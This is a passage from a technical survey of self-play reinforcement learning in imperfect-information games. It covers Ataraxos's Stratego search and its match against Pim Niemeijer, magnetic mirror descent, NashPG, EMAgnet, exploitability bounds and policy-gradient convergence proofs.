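| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 GPUs for a week and 4 GPUs for 4 days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Search during play | none | one extra update per move |

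Sokota and colleagues estimated the cost of training DeepNash from the number of processors used and the training time its corresponding author recalled. The table does not show which approach to the reference policy is better, because the two programs also differ in their networks, update rules and training data. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer runs, so the two programs could not play each other.

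### What search adds

During a game, Ataraxos improves its policy for the position in front of it before each move.

1. A second network, trained on self-play games to predict hidden pieces, generates possible identities for the opponent's pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program makes that move in the generated positions and lets the move network play both sides for up to 40 more moves. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value for the candidate.
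3. The program makes one more update of the kind used in training, but only for the current decision. Two penalties limit the update, one for leaving the move network's policy and one for leaving the reference policy. It then samples a move from the result.

This took about 1.26 seconds per move on a single GPU. Sokota and colleagues measured the effect in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

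| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search (40 moves deep, 1,000 simulated games) | 2218 |
| Smaller search (10 moves deep, 200 simulated games) | 2169 |
| Full search without the penalty for leaving the reference policy | 2174 |
| Full search, predicting hidden pieces as if the opponent moved at random | 2148 |
| Full search without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1733 |

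The full search gains 123 points, an expected score of about 67% against the network alone. The error margins on the search ratings are mostly between 15 and 50 points, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The difference in the last row is too large to be noise. Without the penalty for leaving the network's policy, search makes the program 362 points weaker than no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents do not share, which is the danger of solving a position under fixed beliefs. The penalty keeps the search close to a policy that already mixes its moves.

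### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks on Strategus, the main website for competitive Stratego. Sokota and colleagues paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in later ones. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all 20 games.

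If the games had been independent and the players equally strong, 15 or more wins in 16 decisive games would have had a probability of about 0.00026. The games were not independent, since Niemeijer changed his approach as he learned. But a player who is finding weaknesses should do better as the match goes on, and he won only one game. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won 2.

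The match tested exploitability better than the Gravon games did, because the opponent was strong, knew that the policy was fixed and earned more for winning. It is still a weak substitute for a best response. The opponent had only 20 games, while a program trained against Ataraxos could play millions and might find a weakness that no human has noticed. Tests against older programs reveal even less about exploitability. Ataraxos won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each of five Stratego programs, about the same as DeepNash's record against earlier programs, and Sokota and colleagues conclude that this benchmark is useful only as a sanity check.

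Niemeijer also played two 50-game series of Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces per side. Without search, the Barrage version of Ataraxos won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3. With search, it won 31, lost 14 and drew 5, although by then he knew its starting arrangements. The rise in its score from 55% to 67% could be chance over 50 games, but it is consistent with the Elo ratings. The version without search also beat two other former Barrage world champions, by 29 wins to 17 and by 36 to 12.

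### Work in 2026

Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026) reports that *Nature* has published the Stratego result. The revised paper also applies the same training and search methods to the cooperative card game Hanabi and to dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two. Ataraxos set new records in Hanabi with two to five players and beat the best earlier dou dizhu programs. Low exploitability does not give the same guarantee in these games as in a two-player zero-sum game.

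*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) applies plain policy gradient self-play to a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The only reward was winning or losing, and training took seven days on four GPUs. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the game's public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. As with Ataraxos, training only on the moves with the largest advantages saved time, here halving the time for each round.

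Straka and colleagues also found that a running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. Sokota and colleagues saw similar or better results from such an average in Stratego, with less variation between training runs. This running average mostly reflects recent networks, which are similar to one another, whereas the average policy in the convergence theorems covers the entire run.

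Other researchers have kept the resets and replaced different parts of R-NaD. Yu and colleagues put the penalty directly into the objective of PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, instead of changing the rewards. They suspect that R-NaD does worse than ordinary policy gradient methods on benchmark games because of Neural Replicator Dynamics, not the resetting. Holeček and Lisý run R-NaD on games generated by a learned model of the rules, which reduces the number of real games needed early in training. This matters when real games are slow to run, as in simulations of cyber defence, but much less in Stratego, where the simulator is fast.

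## Magnetic mirror descent and the choice of reference policy

DeepNash resets its reference policy repeatedly, while Ataraxos keeps one reference policy and shrinks the penalty. Both approaches fit a single update rule, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Ataraxos uses in both training and search. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) studied versions of the rule with a fixed reference, a shrinking penalty and a moving reference, and called the reference policy the "magnet".

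### The update and its closed form

At each information state, the new policy is the one that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q_t(a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q_t$ holds the Q-values under the current policies, ρ is the reference policy, and $\pi_t$ is the current policy. The strength α has the same role as λ in the Stratego section. The last term limits how far the policy moves in one update, and a smaller step size η penalizes movement more.

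To solve for the new policy, set the derivative with respect to each π(*a*) equal to a constant *c*, which enforces that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$q_t(a) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_t(a)} = c.$$

Multiplying by η and collecting the terms in log π(*a*) gives

$$(1+\alpha\eta)\log\pi(a) = \log\pi_t(a) + \alpha\eta\log\rho(a) + \eta\,q_t(a) - \eta c,$$

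and therefore

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

With α = 0 this is multiplicative weights, whose running totals of past payoffs grow without limit. When α is positive, each update multiplies these totals by 1/(1 + αη), so older payoffs count for less.

Take the matching pennies policies from earlier, in which player 1 plays heads with probability 0.7 and player 2 with probability 0.6. Let the reference be uniform and α = η = 0.2. Player 1's Q-values are 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. The reference multiplies both actions by the same factor, so it cancels, and the weights are

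$$(0.7\,e^{0.04})^{1/1.04} = 0.7375, \qquad (0.3\,e^{-0.04})^{1/1.04} = 0.3024.$$

Dividing by their sum gives a probability of 0.709 for heads. Multiplicative weights would have given 0.717. The same calculation lowers player 2's probability of heads from 0.6 to 0.559, and exploitability falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

The logarithm of each player's odds of heads shows why the players now spiral inwards. Call these ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. Near the equilibrium the update is approximately

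$$\ell_1 \leftarrow \frac{\ell_1 + \eta\,\ell_2}{1+\alpha\eta}, \qquad \ell_2 \leftarrow \frac{\ell_2 - \eta\,\ell_1}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

The numerators produce the outward spiral of simultaneous gradient steps, and the denominators pull both players inward. Each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 + η²)/(1 + αη)², which is 0.962 here, so the squared distance halves about every 18 steps.

Sokota and colleagues proved a general version. Let *L* be the largest payoff in absolute value. If η is at most α/*L*², each step multiplies the divergence between the current policies and the solution of the penalised game by at most 1/(1 + αη), which is also 0.962 in the example. The guarantee holds for the last iterate and for discrete steps. Each step needs one gradient, whereas extra-gradient needs two.

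In games with several moves, the proof applies to sequence-form policies with a matching form of entropy. Most programs instead apply the update at each information state, using Q-values. This version had no proof in 2022, but it converged in all four small games that Sokota and colleagues tried.

### What a fixed reference converges to

At a fixed point the new policy equals the old one, and the closed form reduces to

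$$\pi(a) \propto \rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}.$$

With a uniform reference this is a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 as a model of players who make mistakes, but less often when the mistake would lose them more. In a game with several moves, applying the condition at each information state gives a different solution than applying it to whole plans. The version applied at each information state is called the agent quantal response equilibrium.

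In plain matching pennies, the quantal response equilibrium is also the Nash equilibrium, because even mixing is optimal. In the biased version from the Stratego section, both players should play heads with probability 0.75. But heads and tails earn the same at that equilibrium, so the quantal response formula gives 0.5. With α = 0.2, the players settle at 0.684 and 0.789. Player 1 plays heads 68% of the time only because heads earns 0.155 more than tails, and could therefore do better by always playing heads. The exploitability of this pair is 0.052.

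As with the quadratic penalty in the Stratego section, a weaker penalty reduces the bias but slows convergence. Lowering α to 0.02 cuts exploitability to about 0.0055, but at the theorem's rate, halving the divergence takes about 8,800 steps instead of 88. Holeček and Lisý cite the remaining exploitability as a reason to prefer Regularised Nash Dynamics, whose resets remove it.

### Shrinking the penalty or moving the reference

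One remedy is to anneal α, which means lowering it during training. For Kuhn poker, Sokota and colleagues set both α and η to 1/√*t* at iteration *t*. The other remedy keeps α constant and lets the reference trail behind the policy:

$$\rho_{t+1}(a) \propto \rho_t(a)^{0.95}\,\pi_{t+1}(a)^{0.05}.$$

After the step worked out above, player 1's reference would move from 0.5 to 0.511. As the policy settles, the reference approaches it and the penalty shrinks to zero, although α has not changed. In 2022 neither remedy had a convergence proof.

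Annealing is delicate when gradients come from sampled games. Yu and colleagues lowered α linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001 in Kuhn poker. Exploitability fell, then rose as the penalty weakened, even when they also lowered the learning rate to zero. They conclude that annealing is inherently unstable under sampling noise. That seems too strong, since Ataraxos anneals its penalty successfully, and Maidment and colleagues reached an exploitability of about 0.02 with annealing in Kuhn poker after a large search over settings. But the schedule clearly needs tuning, and each attempt in a large game takes a lot of compute.

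### The 2022 comparison with CFR

Sokota and colleagues compared both remedies with CFR and its faster variant CFR+ on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, and a 2×2 version of Dark Hex, in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's stones. Every algorithm used exact action values. The last iterates of both MMD variants did about as well as CFR's average policy or better, but CFR+ was the strongest overall. In Leduc poker, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while the earlier tabular method of Perolat and colleagues had needed 200,000.

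This was the first time an ordinary-looking reinforcement learning algorithm, with no averaging and no sequence form, had kept up with CFR on these benchmarks. The moving reference used the same three settings in all four games, whereas the annealing schedules differed from game to game. The moving reference also converged much faster in some games. However, when the algorithms had to estimate values from sampled games without extra variance reduction, a sampling version of CFR generally did better.

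They also trained neural networks on two larger games, 3×3 Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. In this version of Dark Hex, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. To estimate exploitability, they trained an opponent for 10 million steps with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values. A win is worth 1, so an estimate of 1 means the opponent won every game.

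| Policy | 3×3 Dark Hex | Phantom tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| MMD | 0.20 | 0.15 |

MMD was far ahead, but Sokota and colleagues had tuned its α and η and left the other two algorithms at default settings, so we can't infer much from the PPO row about how a tuned PPO would perform. An exploitability of 0.20 is also still large, since an opponent who earns 0.20 per game wins 60% of the time.

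The MMD implementation was a small modification of PPO. Its objective had the usual advantage term, an entropy bonus (equivalent to a penalty for moving away from a uniform reference policy) and a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Many standard PPO implementations contain all three in some form.

### NashPG: solve, reset, repeat

A third way to move the reference is to hold it still until the players settle and then jump to where they are, as Regularised Nash Dynamics does. Yu and colleagues analyse this scheme with MMD as the solver for each round. If *z* is the exact solution of a round with reference ρ, and *e* is any equilibrium of the original game, then

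$$B(e,\rho) \ge B(e,z) + B(z,\rho),$$

where *B* is a Bregman divergence such as KL. This generalises the triangle inequality from the Stratego section, and it means that each round strictly lowers the divergence to equilibrium unless ρ is already an equilibrium.

In the biased game with a uniform reference and α = 0.2, the first round lowers the KL divergence to equilibrium from 0.262 to 0.015. The difference, 0.247, is exactly the divergence between the new policies and the reference. A second round lowers the divergence to equilibrium to 0.001, and exploitability falls from 0.052 to 0.018.

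Summing the inequality over many rounds shows that the moves between rounds cannot total more than the starting divergence, so they must shrink to zero. Any policies that the rounds approach must therefore be unchanged by a further round, and only equilibria have that property. The argument gives no rate of convergence, and Yu and colleagues leave a finite-time bound open.

Their practical algorithm, NashPG, runs PPO with a KL penalty on sampled self-play games and copies the current network into the reference after a fixed number of updates. The theorem does not cover this algorithm. As with Regularised Nash Dynamics, the proof requires an equilibrium that uses every action and an exact solution in every round, whereas NashPG ends each round after 10,000 noisy updates. The theorem also treats a policy as a probability distribution over complete plans, whose number grows exponentially with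 the size of the game. NashPG instead adds up KL divergences at the information states reached in play, so the weight on each state depends on both players' current policies.

Yu and colleagues say that NashPG has no convergence guarantee. The theorem makes the design reasonable, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

Yu and colleagues compared NashPG with MMD using a uniform reference, Regularised Nash Dynamics, neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, a neural version of double oracle. All the methods used the same networks, comparable training budgets and five seeds. NashPG's exact exploitability was about level with that of the other methods in Kuhn poker, and lower or similar in Leduc poker, 3×3 Dark Hex and a version of phantom tic-tac-toe in which a blocked player also loses the turn. These results are plotted as curves. For three larger games, a table gives NashPG's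 average winnings per game against each rival, with means and standard deviations over the seeds and 1,024 games per match.

| Game | MMD | Regularised Nash Dynamics | Neural fictitious self-play | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.008 ± 0.035 | 0.163 ± 0.041 | 0.119 ± 0.050 | 0.153 ± 0.046 |
| Battleship | 0.004 ± 0.007 | 0.107 ± 0.008 | 0.174 ± 0.017 | 0.092 ± 0.008 |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.104 ± 0.064 | 0.163 ± 0.012 | 0.149 ± 0.015 |

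In the first two games a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so 0.163 corresponds to winning about 58% of games. NashPG and MMD were level in those games. In hold'em the payoff is a fraction of a stack of 100 big blinds. If each game was a single hand, NashPG won about 11 big blinds per hand from MMD, while a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 big blinds per hand. MMD and the other rivals must then have been playing very badly, and beating them by a wide margin would be weak evidence that NashPG is near equilibrium.

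In Kuhn and Leduc poker, final exploitability was high when α was very small, because sampling noise dominated, and also when α was very large. A large α moves MMD's solution away from equilibrium, but it only slows NashPG's progress because each reset corrects part of the bias. Training showed no sign of diverging at any α of 0.2 or above.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether Neural Replicator Dynamics is the weak point of Regularised Nash Dynamics, as they suspected, by replacing it with PPO and keeping the rest. The modified algorithm was sometimes worse than the original in Kuhn and Leduc poker but much better in the larger games, where it came close to NashPG. So in those games, the update rule inside each round accounted for most of the gap between Regularised Nash Dynamics and NashPG.

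### EMAgnet: a moving average of network weights

The trailing reference of the 2022 experiments needs a geometric average of probabilities at every information state, which a program cannot store in a large game. Maidment and colleagues average the network's weights instead. After each pass of PPO updates, their method, EMAgnet, changes the reference network's weights by

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \tau\,\theta.$$

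With τ = 0.01, the reference mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates. That is enough, because the reference only has to be a sensible recent policy. EMAgnet also reverses the KL term, using KL($\pi_{\text{ref}}$, π) where MMD uses KL(π, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$). With this form, the penalty is largest when the policy stops playing an action that the reference still plays.

The motive is that a uniform reference policy pulls play towards every action, including hopeless ones. Maidment and colleagues test this on biased rock-paper-scissors, four-card Goofspiel and Kuhn poker, each in three versions. The first is the original game. The second adds a forfeit action to every decision, with a payoff 1 lower than the worst in the original game. In the third, the player must walk across a small grid, unseen by the opponent, to the square for the chosen action, and forfeits if time runs out first.

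In the rock-paper-scissors grid, the player starts four steps from each of three squares and has four moves, with five options for each. At most 18 of the 625 possible walks reach one of the squares, so a player who moves at random forfeits at least 97% of the time. Suppose that the three real actions are worth 0 and a forfeit is worth −2. With a uniform reference and α = 0.5, a player choosing directly among the three actions and a single forfeit button would forfeit 0.6% of the time. On the grid, the same regularization applied at every step makes the best policy forfeit at least 38% of the time, because far more walks end in a forfeit than reach a square.

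Annealing does not solve this. In the paths that Maidment and colleagues plot, a strong uniform penalty keeps the policy near forfeiting. Once the penalty is weak enough for the policy to learn to walk, it is too weak to keep the policy mixing, and the policy settles near a single action. With EMAgnet, the reference stops forfeiting soon after the policy does, and the penalty stays at full strength among the remaining actions.

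The baselines were PPO with an entropy bonus that followed either a linear schedule or a power-law schedule like the one Ataraxos uses. For each method and game, an automated search tried 700 combinations of settings with three seeds each, and the best combination then ran with 24 new or repeated seeds for the final figures. The table gives mean exploitability, which Maidment and colleagues computed exactly. This is possible even in the walking games because a policy on the grid reduces to a set of probabilities for the real actions and for forfeiting.

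| Game | Uniform, linear | Uniform, power law | EMAgnet, latest policy | EMAgnet, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors with forfeits | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Goofspiel with forfeits | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
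| Kuhn poker with forfeits | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors on a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel on a grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker on a grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

In ordinary biased rock-paper-scissors, EMAgnet had no statistically significant advantage, and none of the methods came close to equilibrium. In ordinary Goofspiel and Kuhn poker, its advantage was one or two hundredths. Its large advantages were in the grid games, where it also learned faster. In grid rock-paper-scissors, EMAgnet converged within 2 million steps, while the linear schedule made no progress for about 7 million and the power-law schedule never improved much. In grid Goofspiel, the linear schedule had barely improved after 6 million steps.

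The reference network was often less exploitable than the latest policy, significantly so in four of the nine games. Keeping it requires no extra resources, so a program can play the reference when training ends.

These are small games, and Maidment and colleagues built six of the nine to contain many bad actions. Their experiments do not include NashPG or Regularised Nash Dynamics, whose references also come to put little probability on bad actions, so the results support moving the reference rather than keeping it uniform, but they do not establish which way of moving it is better. A fixed reference can also work in large games if it is well chosen and the penalty shrinks, as it did for Ataraxos in Stratego.

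### How exploitable a penalised solution can be

If the reference is already good, how much can solving the penalised game spoil it? Kubicek and colleagues answered this in August 2026 with a bound. Let *N* be the NashConv of the reference policies and *R* the largest payoff in absolute value. With an entropy-based penalty of strength α, the solution's NashConv is at most

$$N + R\,\sqrt{\frac{4N}{\alpha}}.$$

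The proof starts from the fact that, at the solution, neither player gains in the penalised game by switching back to the reference. Switching back would remove that player's whole penalty, so the penalty is at most the ordinary payoff the player gains by staying away. Summing over both players, their KL divergences from the reference total at most *N*/α. By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence implies a small change in probabilities, which can change a best response's payoff by only a limited amount.

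The bound assumes a fixed reference, an exact solution of the penalised game, and policies written in sequence form or as distributions over complete plans. It does not cover neural networks trained with the penalty applied at each information state, or training that stops early.

The bound is also loose. With payoffs of at most 1, α = 0.2 and a reference with an exploitability of 0.01, so *N* = 0.02, it allows a NashConv of 0.65, or an exploitability of 0.33. Making the reference's exploitability a hundred times smaller shrinks the second term only tenfold. For the uniform reference in the biased matching pennies game, the bound is about 11, although no policies in that game can have a NashConv above 6, and the actual solution has a NashConv of 0.10. The bound is most useful when the reference is near equilibrium, and if *N* is zero, the solution is the reference itself.

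Kubicek and colleagues wanted the bound for search during play, where a program improves its policy for the current position under fixed beliefs about the opponent. The bound limits exploitability only within the position being solved, and exploitability in the full game can rise further. They tested this on rock-paper-scissors and a version of matching pennies that doubles the reward for two tails, starting from policies already close to equilibrium. With a fixed reference, the policy stayed near its starting point. With a moving reference, it drifted to a best response against the assumed opponent, which a real opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a weaker penalty caused a similar drift even with a fixed reference. Moving the reference removes the bias of the penalty, which helps when the program is solving the whole game. Under fixed beliefs, however, the unbiased solution is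 exploitable, so the bias protects the player.

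## Two proofs that policy gradient converges in games with hidden information

Magnetic mirror descent came close to equilibrium in small games in 2022, but nobody had proved that it always would when applied at each information state. Ordinary policy gradient also lacked such a proof after Srinivasan and colleagues corrected their theorems. Two later proofs cover regularised versions of policy gradient, one by Liu and colleagues in 2024 and a stronger one in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025). Both assume a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall and a policy stored as a table, with separate entries for each information state.

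### Dead ends in the space of policies

The payoff is not concave in the action probabilities that policy gradient adjusts. A function is concave if its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Against the blue policy used earlier, red's payoff in rigged matching pennies is 0.7 − 0.4*f* − 0.6*fh*. Playing fair with tails (*f* = 1, *h* = 0) earns 0.3. Rigging, with the unused later choice set to heads (*f* = 0, *h* = 1), earns 0.7. Halfway between them, *f* = *h* = 0.5 earns 0.35, less than the average of 0.5.

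Without concavity, gradient steps can get stuck at a bad policy. Suppose a player can stop for 0 or continue, and after continuing can choose A, which wins 1, or B, which loses 1. If *c* is the probability of continuing and *b* the probability of B, the payoff is *c*(1 − 2*b*). A player who always stops, and would choose B after continuing, has *c* = 0 and *b* = 1. The slope in *b* is −2*c* = 0, because the player never reaches the choice between A and B. The slope in *c* is 1 − 2*b* = −1, but *c* is already 0 and cannot decrease. Gradient steps therefore leave the policy unchanged, although continuing and choosing A would earn 1.

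When both players see the state of the game, most convergence proofs work backwards from the last move. Hidden information rules this out, because the value of a position depends on how the players got there.

### Values from whole games

Liu and colleagues start with the question of which values a program can estimate by playing. They add a third kind of value to the Q-value and the counterfactual value. The trajectory Q-value multiplies the Q-value by the probability that everyone, including the player, brings play to the information state. In rigged matching pennies, suppose red chooses a fair game one time in ten. The three values of then laying tails are:

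| Value | Whose choices it is weighted by | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | nobody's | 0.43 |
| Counterfactual value | blue's and chance's | 0.30 |
| Trajectory Q-value | everyone's | 0.03 |

Played games reach each situation with the same probability that the trajectory Q-value contains, so the program only has to divide the final payoff by the probability of the action it took at that information state. Estimating a counterfactual value would also require dividing by the player's own probability of reaching that state, which in a long game is a product of many small numbers.

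Some sampling methods avoid that division by trying all of one player's actions, but they then visit about the square root of the number of nodes in the tree. For Stratego, Liu and colleagues estimate that this means more than 10^200 information states per iteration, compared with at most 4,000 when playing a single game.

Their algorithm, Q-function based regret minimisation (QFR), repeats these steps.

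1. Play one game with the current policies.
2. Work back from the end. At each decision, take the final payoff and add the regularisation terms from later in the game.
3. Divide by the probability of the action taken. This estimates that action's trajectory Q-value, and the estimate for every other action is zero.
4. At each information state visited, take a regularised step from a stored base policy to get a new base policy. Then take another step from there, with the same estimate, to get the policy for the next game. The repeated estimate serves as a prediction, as in the optimistic methods.
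5. Keep every action above a minimum probability, and leave unvisited information states unchanged.

The regulariser is also new. Earlier theory weighted the penalty at each information state by the player's own probability of reaching it, and estimating that from played games would again require a division. Liu and colleagues instead weight it by everyone's combined probability of reaching the state, and call the result the bidilated regulariser. It equals the expected sum of the penalties in a game, so the program only has to add up the penalties from played games, much as PPO adds an entropy bonus.

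### Why earlier decisions must learn more slowly

Trajectory Q-values are small wherever the player rarely goes, and their scale shifts whenever the player's earlier choices change. The same shifting weight had invalidated the 2018 theorems. Liu and colleagues track the factor *m* that converts the values in use into counterfactual values, which for trajectory Q-values is one divided by the player's own probability of reaching the information state. The minimum action probabilities keep *m* bounded. In the regret bound, the change in *m* from one iteration to the next leaves an error of

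$$\frac{m^{(t)} - m^{(t-1)}}{\eta_s} - \tau\,\mu_{-i}(s),$$

where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at information state *s*, τ is the strength of the regulariser, and $\mu_{-i}(s)$ is the probability that the opponent and chance bring play to *s*. The regulariser therefore cancels the error if *m* changes slowly enough.

The factor at *s* changes only when policies earlier in the game change, so the theorem requires lower learning rates at earlier decisions. The rate at any decision before *s* can be at most $\tau C_s$ times the rate at *s*, where $C_s$ is a constant that depends on the game. If $C_s$ were 1 and τ were 0.1, then in a game with six decisions in a row, the learning rate at the first could be at most a hundred-thousandth of the rate at the last.

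### What best-iterate convergence promises

With learning rates of order 1/√*T*, the divergences between the regularised equilibrium and the base policies in a run of *T* games sum to at most order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. The average divergence is then at most of order 1/√*T*, which gives best-iterate convergence because at least one policy has a divergence no larger than the average.

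The last policy may still be far from equilibrium. To find a good one, Liu and colleagues suggest computing exploitability regularly during training, which requires a pass through the whole game tree. But a policy drawn at random from the run is probably good too, because their bound limits the total divergence over the run, so fewer than one policy in ten can have more than ten times the average.

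Exploitability scales roughly as the square root of the divergence, so it falls roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many games. It can't fall below a floor of order τ, because the policies approach the equilibrium of the regularised game rather than the original game. Lowering τ lowers the floor but requires the learning rates to be further apart.

Liu and colleagues tested QFR on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a small Dark Hex, with 100 runs per setting. It beat magnetic mirror descent and sampled versions of CFR in all four games. BalancedFTRL, an earlier method for learning from sampled games, did slightly better in Liar's Dice, with a NashConv of 0.167 compared with 0.174 for QFR. In these runs QFR used the same learning rate everywhere, which breaks the theorem's condition. The results suggest the condition is stricter than it needs to be, but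 they don't test the algorithm that the theorem covers.

### Gradient dominance

Kalogiannis and Farina get a guarantee for the last policy by a different route, which begins with the dead ends. They show that dead ends disappear if both players keep reaching all of their information states. Let $v(\pi)$ be a player's payoff against a fixed opponent and $v^*$ the payoff of a best response. Then

$$v^* - v(\pi) \;\le\; C\,\max_{\pi'}\,\langle \nabla v(\pi),\, \pi' - \pi\rangle.$$

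The left side is how much the player could still gain, and the right side is a constant times the largest gain that the gradient predicts for a move to any other policy. This property is called gradient dominance. If the gradient predicts no gain, the policy is already a best response.

The payoff is linear in sequence form, a property Kalogiannis and Farina call hidden concavity. Moving the sequence-form vector a hundredth of the way towards a best response therefore closes a hundredth of the gap in payoff. If this move changes the action probabilities by only a limited amount, the payoff must also slope upwards in the action probabilities, in proportion to the gap.

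The limit on that change depends on exploration. An action's probability is its sequence weight divided by the weight of the information state, so a small change in the weights can change the probability a lot when the player almost never reaches that state. In the stopping game, suppose the player has to continue at least 10% of the time. At *c* = 0.1 and *b* = 1, the player earns −0.1 and could earn 1, a gap of 1.1. The gradient now predicts a gain of 0.2 from switching to A, so the constant has to be at least 1.1/0.2 = 5.5. With a 1% minimum, it has to be about 50.

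A floor on each action's probability would also keep every state reachable, but some would be reached very rarely. With a floor of 0.01, a state five decisions deep might come up once in 10^10 games. Kalogiannis and Farina instead have each player explore with probability γ in every game. An exploring player picks one of their own information states at random, plays the actions that lead there and then resumes the normal policy. With γ = 0.01 and 100 information states, the player plays the actions leading to each state in at least one game in 10,000 on average. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an ε-equilibrium with exploration is guaranteed only to be an (ε + 4γ − 2γ²)-equilibrium without it, which adds about 0.04 at γ = 0.01.

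### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Gradient dominance identifies the points where the players can stop, but doesn't guarantee that they will reach one. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is the only point with no predicted gain, yet simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from it. The proof therefore needs a stronger condition, which regularisation provides.

Let *f* be the loss that a player wants to minimise, including the penalty, and let $f^*$ be its lowest value against the opponent's current policy. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition is

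$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(f(x) - f^*\big)$$

for some α > 0 and every *x*. Gradient dominance guarantees a slope in proportion to the remaining gap, whereas the PŁ condition guarantees one in proportion to its square root. With a gap of 0.01 and all constants equal to 1, the two guarantees are slopes of 0.01 and 0.14. A well-chosen gradient step gains an amount in proportion to the squared slope, so under the PŁ condition each step closes a fixed fraction of the gap.

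The penalty makes the loss strongly convex in the sequence form, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least κ, so the gap is at most the squared slope in the sequence form divided by 2κ. By the chain rule, that slope is at most *L* times the slope in the policy, where *L* limits how fast the policy changes with the sequence form. Combining the two bounds gives the condition with α = κ/*L*².

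Matching pennies shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose player 1's *x* is 0.01 and player 2 always plays heads (*y* = 1). Player 2's loss is *xy*, so the gap to the best response is 0.02 and the slope is 0.01. Half the squared slope is 0.00005, which is 0.0025 times the gap. At *x* = 0.001 the ratio is 0.00025, and it keeps falling as *x* approaches 0, so no fixed α > 0 works for every *x*. Adding a penalty of 0.1*y*² to player 2's loss makes α = 0.2 work for every *x*.

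Action probabilities also have to stay valid, and at a boundary the raw gradient can point somewhere the player cannot go. The proximal version of the condition replaces the squared slope with

$$-2\ell\,\min_{z}\Big\{\langle\nabla f(x), z-x\rangle + \tfrac{\ell}{2}\lVert z-x\rVert^2\Big\},$$

where *z* ranges over the allowed policies and ℓ limits how fast the gradient changes. This measures the progress that one permitted step can make. Without constraints, it equals the squared slope.

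Kalogiannis and Farina prove the proximal condition for both players' regularised losses. The constant 1/α grows as 1/τ times a polynomial in 1/γ, the numbers of information states and actions, the reciprocal of the smallest action probability, and $2^D$, where *D* is the depth of the tree.

### Alternating steps at two speeds

The players then update in turn. Player 1, who minimises, chooses *x*, and player 2, who maximises, responds to the new *x*:

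$$x_{t+1} = \text{proj}\big[x_t - \eta_x \nabla_x f(x_t, y_t)\big], \qquad y_{t+1} = \text{proj}\big[y_t + \eta_y \nabla_y f(x_{t+1}, y_t)\big],$$

where "proj" returns the nearest allowed policy. The step sizes differ so that one player learns much faster. Because of the PŁ condition, the faster player stays close to a best response, and the slower one in effect descends on $\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y)$, its loss against the worst opponent. This is close to exploitability descent, with a fast learner in place of the exact best response.

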